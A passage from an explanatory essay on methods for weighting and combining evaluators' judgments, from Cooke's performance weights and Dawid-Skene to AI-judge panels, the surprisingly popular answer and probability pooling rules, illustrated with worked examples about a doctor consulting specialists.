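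Colson and Cooke's own test used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, averaged over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, but their typical advantage fell from 3.4 times to 1.4 times. An update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that they did better in 42 of 49 studies.

The advantage comes from narrower ranges. In the larger set of studies, performance weights had a lower average accuracy score on new questions than equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54), but the performance-weighted combinations were much more informative. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. A decision-maker who mainly fears values outside the stated range might prefer equal weights. The test may also favour performance weights, because a study with ten questions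 leaves only two for testing. Overconfidence is hard to detect with two questions, so the width of the ranges has more influence on the product of the accuracy and information scores.

Even if the method works on average, the weights in a particular study can be unreliable. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions, so there were 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these combinations, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which 13 questions were used. In one of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, performance weights scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights on the original questions but less than half as high on new ones.

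### Are the experts' differences real?

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts' scores differed only by chance. In each of the 49 studies, they randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's experts, 1,000 times. If no expert is consistently better than the others, shuffling shouldn't change the pattern of scores. But the real panel's average accuracy was above the median of the shuffled panels in 42 studies, and above 95% of them in 20 studies, when chance alone would produce two or three.

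So at least some experts consistently give better ranges than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have no real differences between experts. Their conclusion that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights doesn't follow when records are short. The two forecasters with error variances of 1 and 1.2 do differ, but it takes about 120 past forecasts to make use of the difference.

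More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, applied five measures of accuracy to the same 49 studies. They found that four favoured performance weights and that the fifth misses important biases. The result is therefore less likely to depend on Cooke's choice of measure, but the studies are the same and Cooke is a co-author. Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies and found that moderate dependence between the calibration questions would shift more than 5% of the optimised weight in 29% to 44% of the studies. Hemming and colleagues tried the model on 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that performance weights can improve judgments but that nobody can guarantee this in advance.

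The critics also object that the accuracy score isn't a *proper scoring rule*, under which experts get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Cooke says that with a cutoff, the product of the two scores approaches this property as the number of questions grows. He also replies that proper rules for single forecasts can reward the wrong expert. For example, two weather forecasters might each use each probability from 5% to 95%, in steps of ten points, on 100 days. For the first, it rains exactly as often as stated. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The standard quadratic rule gives the second a better score, 0.835 against 0.665, although the second forecaster's probabilities are far from the observed frequencies.

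However, anyone who noticed the pattern could use the second forecaster to predict the weather perfectly. Cooke's measure suits a decision-maker who will take the stated probabilities at face value, but one with a long enough record to correct them should prefer the second forecaster.

### Averaging a few top performers

*The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) proposes a compromise between following the best evaluator and averaging everyone. The decision-maker ranks the evaluators by a sign of ability, such as the accuracy of their recent judgments, and takes a simple average of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, this method was accurate under a wide range of conditions, whereas each of the two extremes did badly in some.

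Suppose ten forecasters make independent, unbiased errors, with a variance of 1 for five of them and 9 for the other five.

| Forecast used | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.50 |
| One of the better five | 1 |
| One of the worse five, chosen by mistake | 9 |
| Average of the better five | 0.20 |
| Average of five, with one of the worse ones included by mistake | 0.52 |

A decision-maker who follows one evaluator loses a lot of accuracy if she picks the wrong one. If she averages five and picks one of them wrongly, she does about as well as if she had averaged all ten. She also only has to identify the top five, which takes less data than estimating ten separate weights. But picking two wrongly would raise the variance to 0.84, so with a very short record she should still average all ten.

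### Learning from feedback

If the doctor faces the same kind of decision again and again and learns the right answer each time, she can adjust the weights as she goes. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's *weighted majority algorithm* (1989) has three steps:

1. Give every evaluator a weight of 1.
2. On each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight.
3. When the correct answer is known, halve the weight of every evaluator who was wrong.

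Here are four rounds with five specialists.

| Round | Yes (total weight) | No (total weight) | Choice | Correct answer | Weights halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B (2) | C, D, E (3) | No | Yes | C, D, E |
| 2 | A, E (1.5) | B, C, D (2) | No | Yes | B, C, D |
| 3 | B, C, D (1) | A, E (1.5) | No | No | B, C, D |
| 4 | A, C (1.125) | B, D, E (0.875) | Yes | No | A, C |

In the third round, the weighted vote gives the doctor the right answer when a simple majority would have been wrong. After four rounds, A and E have each made one mistake and have weights of 0.5, while C has been wrong every time and has a weight of 0.0625.

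The doctor has made three mistakes so far, but there is a limit to how many she can make. Whenever she is wrong, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. With N evaluators the total starts at N, so after M mistakes it is at most N × (3/4)^M. If the best evaluator has made m mistakes, that evaluator's weight alone is (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than this:

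(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M

Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for M gives:

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

With five specialists, the best of whom has made one mistake, the doctor can't have made more than eight.

The proof doesn't assume that the evaluators' errors are independent or that their reliability stays constant. The bound holds even if someone chooses the questions to mislead the panel. Berend and Kontorovich point out that this setting is much more adversarial than theirs, which is why it leads to different weights.

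The guarantee is weak, however. If the best specialist makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the doctor could make up to 246. If the best makes 420, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the number of cases. She can get a better guarantee by reducing the weights of wrong specialists by only 10% and following one specialist chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Her expected number of mistakes is then at most about 121 when the best specialist makes 100, provided that the correct answers don't depend on her random choices.

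The algorithm can also be slow to restore a specialist's weight when she improves. A specialist who has made ten more mistakes than a colleague has 1/1,024 of the colleague's weight. If she then improves, the colleague must make ten more mistakes than she does before their weights are equal again. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) describes a similar problem with related algorithms in weather forecasting. Some of the forecasts were biased and usually did badly, but were useful in certain conditions, and the algorithms couldn't restore their weight quickly enough. Using a separate model to determine when each biased forecast should count, and ignoring it the rest of the time, made the weights change much faster. A doctor could do the same with a specialist who is poor at most scans but good at one rare kind, as long as the doctor can recognise that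 kind before asking.

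## Estimating reliability when no answers are known

Using a track record requires some cases with known answers, and the doctor may have none, because surgeons leave most spots in place and some patients never come back for a second scan. But she can count how often her specialists agree with one another. If at least three of them make independent errors, those counts are enough to work out how reliable each one is.

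### Working back from agreement to reliability

Suppose three specialists judge the same scans, and each is equally reliable on cancers and on harmless spots. Specialists 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is:

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The algebra is easier on a different scale. Let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Let c be twice the agreement rate minus one. The formula then becomes:

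c₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

Two specialists provide only one such equation, which has many solutions. An agreement rate of 74%, for instance, fits reliabilities of 90% and 80%, but also 98% and 75%. A third specialist brings the number of equations to three, with three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that contain a₁ and dividing by the other one gives:

a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
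| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

For specialist 1, a₁² is 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the reliability is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for specialist 2 and 70% for specialist 3.

However, a₁ could also be −0.8. Three specialists who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often as these three. The doctor can't rule this out from the agreement rates, so she has to assume that most of her specialists do better than chance.

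She also needs a lot of scans. With 100 scans, the estimate for specialist 1 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 points if she knew the answers. Without the answers, she would need about seven times as many scans to reach that 3-point precision.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

Suppose two of the specialists are identical copies who are right 70% of the time, and the third is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the independent specialist 66% of the time. The formula in effect treats the copies' verdicts as the correct answers, so it gives the copies a reliability of 100% and the independent specialist 66%.

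Much weaker dependence also distorts the ratings.

| Correlation between the two weaker specialists' errors | Their estimated reliability | Estimate for the independent specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.19 | 78% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 73% |
| 1 | 100% | 66% |

A correlation of 0.19 is enough to hide the difference between them, and a correlation of 0.4, about the average Kohli found among AI judges, reverses their order.

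With three specialists, the doctor cannot detect the problem. A fourth lets her check for it, because independent errors imply that c₁₂ × c₃₄ equals c₁₃ × c₂₄. If specialists 1 and 2 are the copies, specialist 3 is right 90% of the time and specialist 4 is right 80% of the time, the two products are 0.48 and 0.08, so the errors are not independent.

But the check misses an error that everyone shares, because agreement measures how well evaluators judge whatever they are all judging, which may not be what the doctor asked about. Suppose all the specialists are judging whether a spot has a spiky edge, and spikiness matches cancer 70% of the time. A specialist who is right about the edge 90% of the time would get a rating of 90%, although she is right about cancer only 66% of the time.

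### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for medical records. It allows more than two possible answers and estimates, for each evaluator, the probability of each response given each true answer. It can therefore handle the cautious specialist who finds nearly all cancers but also raises many false alarms. According to the documentation for the statistical software Stan, the method is fairly easy to extend to cases where some evaluators haven't judged every item.

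A common version works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each scan as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to estimate each evaluator's error rates and how common each answer is.
3. Use those estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer for each scan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. If a scan has a 70% chance of showing cancer, step 2 counts it as 0.7 of a cancer and 0.3 of a harmless spot.

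Suppose three specialists judge 100 scans, half of which show cancer. All three agree on 51 scans. Specialist 3 disagrees with both of the others on 23, specialist 2 on 15 and specialist 1 on 11. We would expect these numbers if specialists 1, 2 and 3 were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, respectively. To keep the example short, each specialist has a single error rate rather than a full table.

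| | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the majority | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one repetition | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After four repetitions | 88.4% | 81.2% | 70.4% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Specialist 3 starts with too high a rating because his own vote helps to form the majority. The repetitions correct this by giving the majority less weight when specialist 1 disagrees with it. The probability that the majority is right on those 11 scans falls from 70% to 51%. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and here the estimate for specialist 1 takes about a dozen repetitions to get within half a percentage point of 90%.

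The algorithm can't stop the two copies from outvoting the doctor. They form the majority on every scan, so they start with a rating of 100%. Step 3 then treats their verdicts as certain, and repeating the steps doesn't change the result.

### Versions for AI judges

Developers often use AI judges because they don't have human answers, so several researchers have adapted these ideas to panels of language models. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses how much data Dawid-Skene needs. On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 cells, and with only 50 items, 86% of the cells contain fewer than five observations.

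AGORA gives each item a single quality score and describes each judge with five numbers. One is the judge's sensitivity, which measures how strongly its ratings respond to quality. The other four mark the quality levels at which the judge moves from one rating to the next. A lenient judge and a harsh one can therefore give different ratings to the same item without either losing influence. A judge's influence grows roughly with the square of its sensitivity, and the model pushes the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero.

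Ahn tested five judges on three tasks and measured the correlation between the combined ranking and one based on human ratings.

| Task | Items | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| News summaries | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| Translation | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
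| Translation | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA's lead over Dawid-Skene is at most 0.010 on the full sets and 0.010 to 0.021 with 50 items. Part of the lead may come from Ahn's treating the ratings as unordered categories when running Dawid-Skene, which did not take into account that a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 1 is.

The method is most useful when the judges on a panel differ in reliability. When Ahn added as many as eight judges that rated the news summaries at random, the plain average's correlation fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. But AGORA requires every judge's sensitivity to be positive, so it can ignore a judge that is reliably wrong but can't reverse its ratings, which would be better. It also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once an item's quality is fixed.

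In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use judges that compare two texts at a time. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, each text has a quality score, and the probability that a judge prefers one text to another depends on the difference between their scores. Their version, BT-sigma, divides this difference by a number specific to each judge. If one text's score is 1 unit higher, a judge with a value of 1 prefers it with probability 73%, and a judge with a value of 4 with probability only 56%. The model estimates the texts' scores and the judges' values together, and gives less discriminating judges less influence.

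When eight small open models judged news summaries, BT-sigma's rankings had a correlation of 0.505 with human rankings, compared with 0.494 for the same method without the judges' reliability estimates and 0.452 for simple averaging. However, the best judge alone reached 0.504. The reliability estimates also reflected consistency more than accuracy. They had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself (by preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X), but 0.72 with how well it matched the human rankings. The method could therefore give a lot of weight to a judge that always prefers the longer text, because such a judge never contradicts itself.

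*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) uses a simpler rule that weights each judge by its average agreement with the rest of the panel. On 900 responses, this raised the correlation with automatic measures of quality only from 0.238, for the plain average, to 0.246. The best single judge reached 0.31. Dawid-Skene reached 0.178, below the plain average, although it had beaten the average on all three of Ahn's full sets. Apartsin and Aperstein had to sort continuous scores into categories before using Dawid-Skene, which may have discarded some information.

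They also ranked thirteen language models on science questions. Weighting the judges by agreement raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.88 to 0.92. Weighting the questions by how well they separated the models helped at least as much, raising it from 0.88 to 0.94, and doing both raised it to 0.95.

Their experiments show that such methods can fail when judges share an error. When they added six judges that scored at random to a panel of four, the weighted correlation stayed at 0.25, because random judges don't agree with anyone and so lose their weight. But when they added five judges that shared an error, those five received all the weight and the ranking was reversed. Apartsin and Aperstein recommend choosing judges from different developers to prevent this, but Kohli's results suggest that this helps only a little.

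Without known answers, methods that use only the evaluators' judgments cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Qian and colleagues accept that this limit applies to every method, but asking the evaluators an additional question can sometimes separate the two.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), most participants said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, probably because it is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and methods that estimate reliability from agreement would count the people who knew this as unreliable.

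Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would answer. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, the average prediction for yes was higher than its actual share of the vote. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predict, which here is no.

To see why this should work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not which situation they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is therefore below the average prediction if Philadelphia is not the capital, and above it if it is.

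Asking people how confident they are can't replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model in which people apply Bayes' rule correctly to two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
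| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but opposite correct answers, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including questions about state capitals, general knowledge, and the prices of artworks, and photographs of skin lesions classified by dermatologists. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which they also asked about confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

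The gain varied a lot between subjects. It was 48% on state capitals, but those questions had the same form as the Philadelphia example, so an unusual number of them may have been misleading. It was 14% on general knowledge, where most people predicted a fairly even split, so the rule had few chances to overturn a majority.

The rule can help experts, as it did with the artworks. Expensive works are rare, so professionals who are unsure about a painting tend to guess a low price, and a vote counts this same background knowledge once for every voter. A typical professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect needed only about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to classify a work as expensive.

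Rutchick and colleagues (2020) later tested the rule by using it to predict upcoming football games, basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. They found that it did slightly better than other methods when the forecasters had demonstrated their expertise.

The rule can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, and if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it will be wrong. A person can also manipulate the rule by predicting that few others will choose her preferred answer, which makes that answer look surprisingly popular. The rule works best with large groups. In a panel of five specialists, a single vote changes the actual share by 20 percentage points, so a result can easily look surprising by chance.

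### Evaluators who rate one another

The doctor could also ask one specialist to judge how good the others are. Academic conferences do something similar when they appoint senior researchers as chairs to oversee the reviewers. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2025), Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei model a chair who never learns the right answers and rates each reviewer by how often they agree with her. She then weights each reviewer by the log-odds of that rating.

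In one example, five reviewers are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. Following the strongest reviewer is the best rule and is right 90% of the time. A chair who is right only 60% of the time would agree with the strongest reviewer 58% of the time, with the 70% reviewer 54% of the time and with each of the others 52% of the time. As estimates of the reviewers' accuracy, these agreement rates are far too low, but they are in the right order, and a weighted vote based on them is right 89.8% of the time.

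This works because c for the chair and a reviewer is the product of their a values. If the chair is even slightly better than chance, her ratings of the reviewers are therefore shrunk towards 50% but stay in the right order. If she knew her own a, she could undo the shrinkage by dividing each c by it. Her a is 0.2 and her c with the strongest reviewer is 0.16, so that reviewer's a is 0.16/0.2, or 0.8, which corresponds to 90%.

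A chair who is worse than chance makes the panel much less accurate. If she were right 40% of the time, she would give all five reviewers negative weights, and the panel would be right only 10% of the time.

Abramowitz and colleagues used simulations to compare using a fifth person as a reviewer with using them as a chair. When members' reliabilities were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, five reviewers with a simple majority were right 89.7% of the time, while four reviewers and a chair were right 91.3% of the time. Having more than one chair didn't help further. When the range also included people worse than chance, turning a reviewer into a chair nearly always reduced accuracy. They conclude that conferences may have too many layers of oversight. However, the chairs in their simulations don't vote and are no more reliable on average than the reviewers.

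Other methods have evaluators rate each other and give more influence to the ratings of highly rated evaluators. This can reward a clique. Suppose each of three specialists has ten points to divide between the other two. If A and B give all their points to each other and C divides hers equally, C ends up with no influence, however good she is.

### A novice facing two experts

Suppose a patient hears from one specialist that her spot is cancer and from another that it is harmless. She can't read scans and has no record of past cases. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, describes five kinds of evidence that such a novice might use:

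- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who can assess expertise think of each expert, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

The patient may not understand the arguments well enough to judge them directly. Goldman suggests she can still notice when one expert answers the other's objections and gets no reply, though a quick reply may only show skill in debate. Arguments become more useful when experts share sources, because the arguments can help her see what each opinion is based on.

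Before she counts supporters, she needs to know whether they share a source. Seven specialists who all repeat one laboratory report count as a single opinion, as do the three who had the same teacher. Three independent specialists can therefore outweigh the seven.

Goldman argues that followers who would agree with their leader whether or not the leader was right add no evidence. Followers who sometimes judge for themselves add a little. Suppose a colleague copies the first specialist half the time and otherwise judges independently, and those independent judgments are right 80% of the time. If the first specialist says cancer, the colleague will agree with probability 0.9 if the patient has cancer and 0.6 if not. The colleague's agreement therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.5, compared with 4 for an equally reliable specialist who always judges independently.

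Qualifications have a similar weakness. If the examiners learned from the same teachers as the specialists, they may approve of candidates who share their mistakes. A certificate is better evidence if candidates had to pass a test on cases with known outcomes. A certificate also can't help the patient choose between two specialists who both have it.

A financial interest can also act as a shared source. If one company pays several of the specialists, they may all err in the same direction, and the patient should be wary of counting their opinions separately.

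Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Even someone who doesn't understand astronomy can check whether a predicted eclipse took place. Records also provide a check on whether the experts' shared sources are accurate, which agreement can't provide. But the patient still has to ask whether the records reflect each specialist's own judgment. Suppose seven specialists were each right in 18 of the same 20 cases because they all used the same software. With the Bayesian weights described earlier, their seven matching opinions should together multiply the odds of cancer by about 6, but she would multiply the odds by about 400,000 if she mistook the specialists for independent judges.

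## Combining probabilities, including one's own

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how sure a specialist is, so the doctor may prefer to ask for probabilities. She then needs a pooling rule to combine them. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) use an example of three epidemiologists to compare the main rules. Anya thinks there is a 20% chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030, Bon thinks 60% and Carys thinks 70%.

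*Linear pooling* averages the probabilities, which gives 50%. The weights can be unequal. If Carys works mainly on other diseases, weights of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 give 46%. (Cooke's performance weights are one way of choosing them.)

*Geometric pooling* multiplies the *n* probabilities given for each outcome, takes the *n*th root of each product and rescales the results to add up to 1. The cube root of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 is 0.438 for eradication, and the cube root of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 is 0.458 for non-eradication. The pooled probability of eradication is 0.438/(0.438 + 0.458), or 48.9%.

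*Multiplicative pooling* leaves out the root. The products are 0.084 and 0.096, so the result is 0.084/0.180, or 46.7%.

On a yes-or-no question, geometric pooling averages the log-odds and multiplicative pooling adds them. The three rules give nearly the same result for polio because the epidemiologists' opinions fall on both sides of 50%. The results can differ much more when all the opinions fall on the same side.

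### What the evaluators have in common

Suppose two specialists each say that a spot has an 80% chance of being cancer. Linear and geometric pooling both give 80%. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the two specialists' odds, each 4 to 1, to give 16 to 1, or 94%.

The right answer depends on where the specialists started. If both started at 50% and then saw separate evidence, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4, so 94% is correct. But perhaps both started at 80% because four in five such patients have cancer. Then neither has found anything that changes the odds, and the answer is still 80%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, derive a correction for this. For n evaluators with the same prior and separate evidence, it comes to:

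combined odds = (product of the reported odds) ÷ (prior odds)^(n − 1)

| Shared prior | Effect of each specialist's evidence on the odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | multiplied by 36 | 99.3% |
| 50% | multiplied by 4 | 94% |
| 80% | none | 80% |
| 90% | divided by 2.25 | 64% |

In the last row, two reports of 80% combine to less than 80% because each specialist found evidence against cancer. The prior also matters for the epidemiologists. With separate evidence, their combined probability of eradication would be 93% if they all started at 20% and 14% if they all started at 70%.

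Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when all the evaluators have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, and multiplicative pooling when their information is separate. Neither method suits a group in which some evaluators share evidence that others lack, or in which the separate pieces of evidence are correlated. Pooling may be unnecessary if one evaluator has seen everything the others have, as in Elkin and Pettigrew's example of the head of an intelligence organisation who reads every officer's report.

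They also show that geometric pooling discards evidence when evaluators have seen different data. Suppose Taj sees a coin land heads 20 times in 100 tosses, Ursula sees it land heads 80 times in 200, and each assigns a probability to every possible bias of the coin. Geometric pooling of these probabilities gives the same result as pooling their priors and then learning of 50 heads in 150 tosses, which is half the evidence they have between them. Multiplicative pooling counts all 300 tosses, but it counts a shared prior twice unless the decision-maker divides it out.

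Often she won't know how much the evidence overlaps. Suppose the prior is 50% and each of two specialists always reports either 80% or 20%, with perfect calibration. We can score a probability by its squared distance from 1 if the answer is yes and from 0 if it is no, so lower scores are better.

| | Separate evidence | Identical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist's report | 0.160 | 0.160 |
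| Average of both | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Multiplicative pooling | 0.118 | 0.180 |

Averaging never does worse here than using a single report, while multiplying does best if the reports rest on separate evidence and worst if they don't. If these are the only two possibilities, the doctor should multiply only if she thinks the chance of separate evidence is at least about 60%.

### Is the average accurate or only fair?

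Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of finding the truth. Elkin and Pettigrew offer two arguments that it also serves accuracy.

In one example, three people guess the weight of a marrow that weighs 91 kg. Lila says 100 kg, Mona 94 and Nomy 93. Their squared errors are 81, 9 and 4, which average 31.3. The average guess is 95.7 kg, and its squared error is only 21.8. Whenever guesses differ, the squared error of their average is smaller than the average of their squared errors, and the gap equals the variance of the guesses. So a decision-maker who can't tell the guessers apart should expect the average to beat a guesser picked at random. But Nomy's guess was better than the average, and the result doesn't show that averaging is the best use of the guesses. Averaging also gains nothing when the two specialists both say 80%, because their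 judgments have no variance.

The other argument is that a group shouldn't adopt probabilities if every member expects some alternative to be more accurate. For example, all three epidemiologists would expect 70% to be more accurate than 75%. Under the usual measures of accuracy, only weighted averages pass this test. The two specialists' 94% fails, since each expects 80% to be more accurate. However, they expect this only because neither has learned from the other's report. If they understood that their evidence was separate, both would move to 94%. The test therefore suits a panel that wants to publish a figure every member can accept, but is less useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the patient has cancer.

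### Conditions on a pooling rule

Another approach is to list conditions that a good rule should meet and check which rules meet them. The table covers the basic versions of the three rules, excluding versions that give one evaluator all the weight.

| Condition | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result for an event depends only on the probabilities reported for that event | Yes | No | No |
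| If all evaluators give the same probabilities for everything, so does the result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Events that every evaluator considers independent stay independent | No | No | No |
| News that everyone receives has the same effect before and after pooling | No | Yes | Only if it does no more than rule possibilities out |
| News has the same effect whether one evaluator receives it before pooling or the group receives it afterwards | No | No | Yes |

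The first condition makes pooling easy, because a panel can deal with one event at a time. It also prevents a kind of manipulation, because nobody can change the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail. Geometric pooling doesn't meet this condition. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two forecasters who both put the chance of no rain at 50% but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. The pooled chance of no rain stays at 50% if the panel pools only "rain" and "no rain", but rises to 51.5% if it pools heavy rain, light rain and no rain.

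But the condition is less attractive for artificial combinations of events. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, give the example of "a blizzard or an interest-rate increase". It would be odd to settle the probability of this combination without considering what the evaluators think about blizzards and interest rates separately.

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that meets both of the first two conditions. Each evaluator's weight must also be the same for every event, so the panel can't give each person more weight on her own subject. Suppose one forecaster gives snow, rain and dry weather 60%, 20% and 20%, and another gives them 20%, 20% and 60%. If the panel follows the first on snow and the second on dry weather, those two probabilities add up to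 120%.

The second condition fails in cases like the two reports of 80%, though it seems obvious. When evaluators reach the same high probability from separate evidence, together they know more than any one of them does.

**Updating before or after pooling.** Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, wondering whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Suppose Daniel thinks there is a 90% chance that Sugar won yesterday and, if she did, an 80% chance that she will win today. Fang's figures are 10% and 40%. They then read that Sugar did win yesterday.

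If they update first and then average, the result is (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%. If they average first, the group's probability that Sugar won yesterday is 50%, and its probability that she wins on both days is (72% + 4%)/2, or 38%. Once they learn that she won yesterday, the group's probability of a win today is therefore 38/50, or 76%. Geometric pooling gives 62% in either order.

Dietrich and List object that a rule like averaging lets someone influence the result by choosing when to release information. Elkin and Pettigrew are less worried. The 76% is also a weighted average of 80% and 40%, with nine tenths of the weight on Daniel. He thought yesterday's win nine times as likely as Fang did, so perhaps he has earned the extra weight and the mistake is to keep the weights equal after the news.

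Multiplicative pooling can count shared evidence more than once when that evidence changes the odds without ruling anything out. Suppose a blood test doubles the odds of cancer, and three specialists all take it into account before the doctor pools their probabilities. Multiplicative pooling counts the test three times and multiplies the odds by 8. If only one specialist knows about the test, multiplicative pooling correctly counts it once, which is why Dietrich and List recommend the rule for private information.

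**Creating a correlation.** Bill and Sue have opinions about a biased coin and about today's weather, and both believe the coin and the weather are unrelated.

| | Heads | Rain | Heads and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Sue | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Average | 42.5% | 55% | 20.75% |

If the coin and the weather were independent under the averaged probabilities, the chance of both heads and rain would be 0.425 × 0.55, or 23.375%, but it is 20.75%. The averages make the chance of rain 49% if the coin lands heads and 60% if it lands tails, though neither Bill nor Sue believes that rain depends on the coin. The cause is the same as in the horse race. Sue thought heads more likely than Bill did, so heads shifts weight towards Sue, who also thinks rain less likely.

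Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a practical danger, and describe a bookmaker who exploits it. He buys four bets from Bill and Sue, one on each combination of coin and weather, and each pays $1,000 if it wins. The prices add up to $947.50, and exactly one bet must win, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens. But they lose because they price two of the bets from their averaged probabilities for the combinations and the other two by multiplying their averages for coin and weather, which ignores the correlation that averaging created. If they priced all four from the averaged probabilities for the combinations, the total would be $1,000 and the bookmaker would gain nothing.

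In this example, geometric or multiplicative pooling of the four combinations would keep coin and weather independent, but neither rule preserves independence for every pair of events. Dietrich and List doubt that a rule should always have to, because two events can be independent in everyone's probabilities by accident. They think only independence that comes from causal structure is worth preserving.

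### Treating the reports as data

A decision-maker who applies Bayes' rule in full doesn't need a pooling rule. She treats the fact that both specialists said 80% as an observation, and estimates how probable that observation would be if the patient had cancer and if the patient didn't. Dietrich and List call this *supra-Bayesian* pooling.

Suppose each specialist says 80% for 30% of cancers and 10% of harmless spots. One such report multiplies the odds of cancer by 3. If the specialists were conditionally independent, two such reports would multiply the odds by 9. But the records show that they both say 80% for 15% of cancers and 3% of harmless spots, so the two reports together multiply the odds by only 5. From a prior of 10%, the probability rises to 36%. This method accounts for both bad calibration and shared errors, because the doctor uses the specialists' records and doesn't have to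 treat 80% as the actual probability of cancer.

The approach is difficult to use because it needs so much information. If five specialists report probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, each can give 11 different reports, which makes 161,051 possible combinations. The doctor needs the probability of every combination twice, once for cancers and once for harmless spots. If she assumes conditional independence, she needs only 110 figures, but she loses the protection against shared errors. Dietrich and List say it is unclear where such a rich model could come from or how a group could agree on one, though they accept that a strict Bayesian may regard the approach as the only rational one.

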